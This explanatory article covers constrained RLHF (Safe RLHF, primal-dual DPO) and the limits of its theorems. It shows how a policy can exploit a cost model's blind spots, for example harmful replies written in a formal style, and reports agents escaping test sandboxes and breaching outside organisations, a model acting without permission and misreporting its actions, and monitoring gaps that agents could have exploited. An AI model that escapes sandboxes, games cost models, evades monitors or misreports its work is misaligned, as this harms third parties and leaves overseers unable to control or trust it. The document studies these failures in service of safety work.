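A reply that scores 2 points higher then wins 88% of comparisons.

With a single score, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is safer, but a detailed answer is more helpful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Annotators marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked each pair of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

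These rankings train a reward model $R$ and a cost model $C$. A limit on cost needs a fixed zero point, which rankings alone can't provide, because adding 10 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to fix it, fitting the cost model so that $\sigma(C)$ also predicts the probability that an annotator calls the reply harmful. A cost of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

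Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most 0. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for all possible replies, Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\left[R(x,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\left[C(x,y)\right]+d\le0.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply and $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. The Lagrange multiplier follows a moving average of the cost, much as in PPO-Lagrangian. Because these costs can be negative, very safe replies can offset harmful ones. With $d=3$, a model meets the limit if all its replies have a cost of −3, and annotators would call about 5% of those replies harmful. A model also meets the limit if half its replies have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 4, but annotators would then call 49% of them harmful.

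Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, each with newly annotated replies and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts it handled badly. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. The experiment shows that the method can work on single replies to prompts that its designers selected, but not how close the model came to the best permitted policy.

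### A bound on lost reward and violation

Later methods changed the constraint or the way of training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several others. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the distribution of costs as well as its average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text.

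Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, prove a guarantee for the final policy. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to human comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty, the best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is

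$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Comparing a trained policy's probabilities with the reference model's therefore reveals the score the policy was trained on, up to a constant for each prompt. The penalty also makes the policy change gradually with $\lambda$, as the randomness bonus does in the last-iterate theorems.

The algorithm works as follows:

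1. It trains one model on the helpfulness comparisons, which supplies the reward part of the formula.
2. For the current $\lambda$, it trains a second model on the harm comparisons.
3. It samples replies from the second model, asks annotators several times whether each is safe, and raises or lowers $\lambda$ according to the estimated average cost.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, it returns a mixture of the $K$ models.

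With probability at least $1-\delta$, the lost reward and the excess cost both stay within bounds that shrink towards zero as the numbers of rounds, comparisons and annotators' answers increase. The theorem therefore guarantees relaxed feasibility, and "best" includes the penalty for leaving the reference model. The theorem requires that some policy stay below the limit by a margin, as a model that refuses harmful questions would. The developer must also know a bound on the multiplier, annotators must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the comparisons must cover the replies that good policies give. A second version of the algorithm drops this last condition by collecting new comparisons during training, with a bonus for unfamiliar replies.

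Both bounds contain the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible replies, because the proofs treat every prompt-reply pair as a separate case. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ replies of just ten tokens. The first bound is small only if each pair that a good policy uses appears in more comparisons than there are possible pairs. The theorem thus has the same problem as the tabular bounds, on a far larger scale. Du and colleagues (2025) leave policies with a limited set of parameters, such as neural networks, to future work.

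Their program also departs from the theorem. It either fixes $\lambda$ or adjusts it using an open-source cost model in place of expensive human answers. On one of two sets of test prompts, it did better than all the methods they compared it with, but on the other it did worse than the final Safe RLHF model, which has no such theorem.

Du and colleagues (2025) know of three earlier analyses with guarantees for the final policy. One has an error term that can be arbitrarily large if the developer picks the wrong multiplier. Another assumes that the best policy under the learned cost model is feasible, which is hard to verify. The third mainly studies the error from representing the policy with a limited set of parameters.

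### How an error in the cost model becomes harm

In most CMDP theorems, the costs are known and the learner has to find out where its actions lead. When a chat model writes a single reply, the transitions are known exactly, because each new token is added to the text, but the costs have to be learned from people.

Let $c$ be the true cost and $\hat c$ the learned one. For any policy,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[c]=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat c]+\mathbb E_\pi[c-\hat c].$$

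If training brings the measured cost $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat c]$ exactly to the limit, the true cost differs from the limit by the last term. As with a simulator's errors, more samples don't reduce this gap.

Suppose harmful replies have a cost of 1, other replies have a cost of 0, and at most 5% of replies may be harmful. Suppose also that the cost model never flags a harmless reply but misses 14% of harmful ones. Dai and colleagues' third-round cost model misclassified about 14% of test replies, so an error rate of this size is realistic. If the misses are random, a language model whose measured rate of harmful replies is exactly 5% has a true rate of $0.05/0.86$, or about 5.8%.

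But training pushes the policy towards harmful replies that the cost model misses. Suppose the model detects every harmful reply in plain language and none in a formal style, and 14% of the harmful test replies were formal, so its test accuracy is the same as before. Of 1,000 prompts, 300 now ask for something harmful, and answering them gets more reward than refusing. If plain answers get slightly more reward than formal ones, the best policy under the learned cost answers 50 of these prompts plainly and 250 formally. The measured rate of harmful replies is still 5%, but the true rate is 30%, six times the limit.

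A training loop that relies on the cost model can't detect this by itself. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, likewise estimates the expected cost from a moving average of the cost model's output. Dai and colleagues reduced the problem by annotating new replies and retraining the cost model in each round. Their figure of 2.45% comes from human labels, so it is better evidence of safety than the measured constraint. But annotators can also miss harm, especially if judging a reply takes expertise they don't have.

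### Agents that left their test environments

An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs programs, reads their output and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

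The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

None of these runs tested a CMDP algorithm, so they aren't evidence against the theorems. But they show that the theorems' assumptions poorly fit how such agents are trained and tested.

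| Assumption | Chat model writing one reply | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| The cost function is known | fails | fails |
| The learner observes the state | holds for the text, roughly for the user's situation | fails |
| The data cover the relevant situations | holds roughly for common prompts | fails |
| The learner can start again | holds | holds only while the sandbox stays closed |
| The environment is stable | holds roughly | fails |

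A cost function for an agent has to capture more than the content of a reply, because whether a command is harmful can depend on who owns the machine and what the user has authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. Such dishonesty can also corrupt the cost data if annotators rely on an agent's own account of its actions.

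A chat model observes the whole conversation but not the user, so it may be unable to distinguish a nurse asking about dangerous doses from someone in crisis. An agent observes even less of what matters, because its only information about a computer system is the output of its tools. In a misconfigured evaluation, a real company's server can look just like a practice target. The agent's problem is then partially observable, and both learning and planning can be intractable for such problems.

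Coverage is already difficult for chat models. Dai and colleagues had to add prompts after attacks exposed weaknesses the original set had missed. Agents can also find routes that nobody knew existed, and no training set can include examples of those in advance. When OpenAI later had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments, the agents discovered previously unknown software flaws.

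After a chat model gives a bad reply in training, training continues with the next prompt, and the developer's staff and annotators may be the only people who see the reply. Developers can also restore an agent's sandbox after each attempt, but they can't undo what the agent did outside it. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

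The rule that adds a token to a text never changes, but the prompts do, partly because users keep looking for ones that get past the safeguards. An agent can also change its environment by exploring it. For example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and its developers published new versions after OpenAI reported it. When hundreds of agents share information, each agent's environment includes others whose behaviour may also change.

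### Monitoring and pausing

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff should pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring increases the monitored models' use of computing power by about 20%.

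This system limits how long a violation can continue. Unlike a safe-exploration theorem, it doesn't certify an action before the agent takes it, so its value depends on how much damage an agent can do within an hour.

The September incident tested the system during a real training run. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

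OpenAI also replayed the July records through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, so they would have caught the incident in time for staff to intervene. The replay is weaker evidence that they would catch a future incident, because the engineers already knew what had happened in July and future agents may behave differently.

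In a pilot review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

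### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both developing and deploying advanced AI systems.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

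OpenAI's guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, use their own models to look for ways out of the sandbox, and store records where agents can't alter them. Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, so a model that passes would need a separate argument for deployment.

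A theorem could be part of a safety case, but the developer would also have to justify its assumptions. To assume resets, for example, the developer would need evidence that an agent's actions can't affect anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI has since tried to make this true by changing the environment. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after cutting the training systems off from the internet and attacking them with its own agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls the result an "offline world".

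In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that staff can also halt a research run's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

Offline training makes resets more realistic, but it also makes the training environment a simulator. Once OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work, it can have access to the internet, internal messages and company code. A policy that behaved well offline may meet situations it never saw in training, and the simulator's errors matter as they do for a pump or a robot. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and system-level controls at that stage, when the sandbox is no longer the main protection.

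Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by OpenAI's leaders that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross defined capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

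OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
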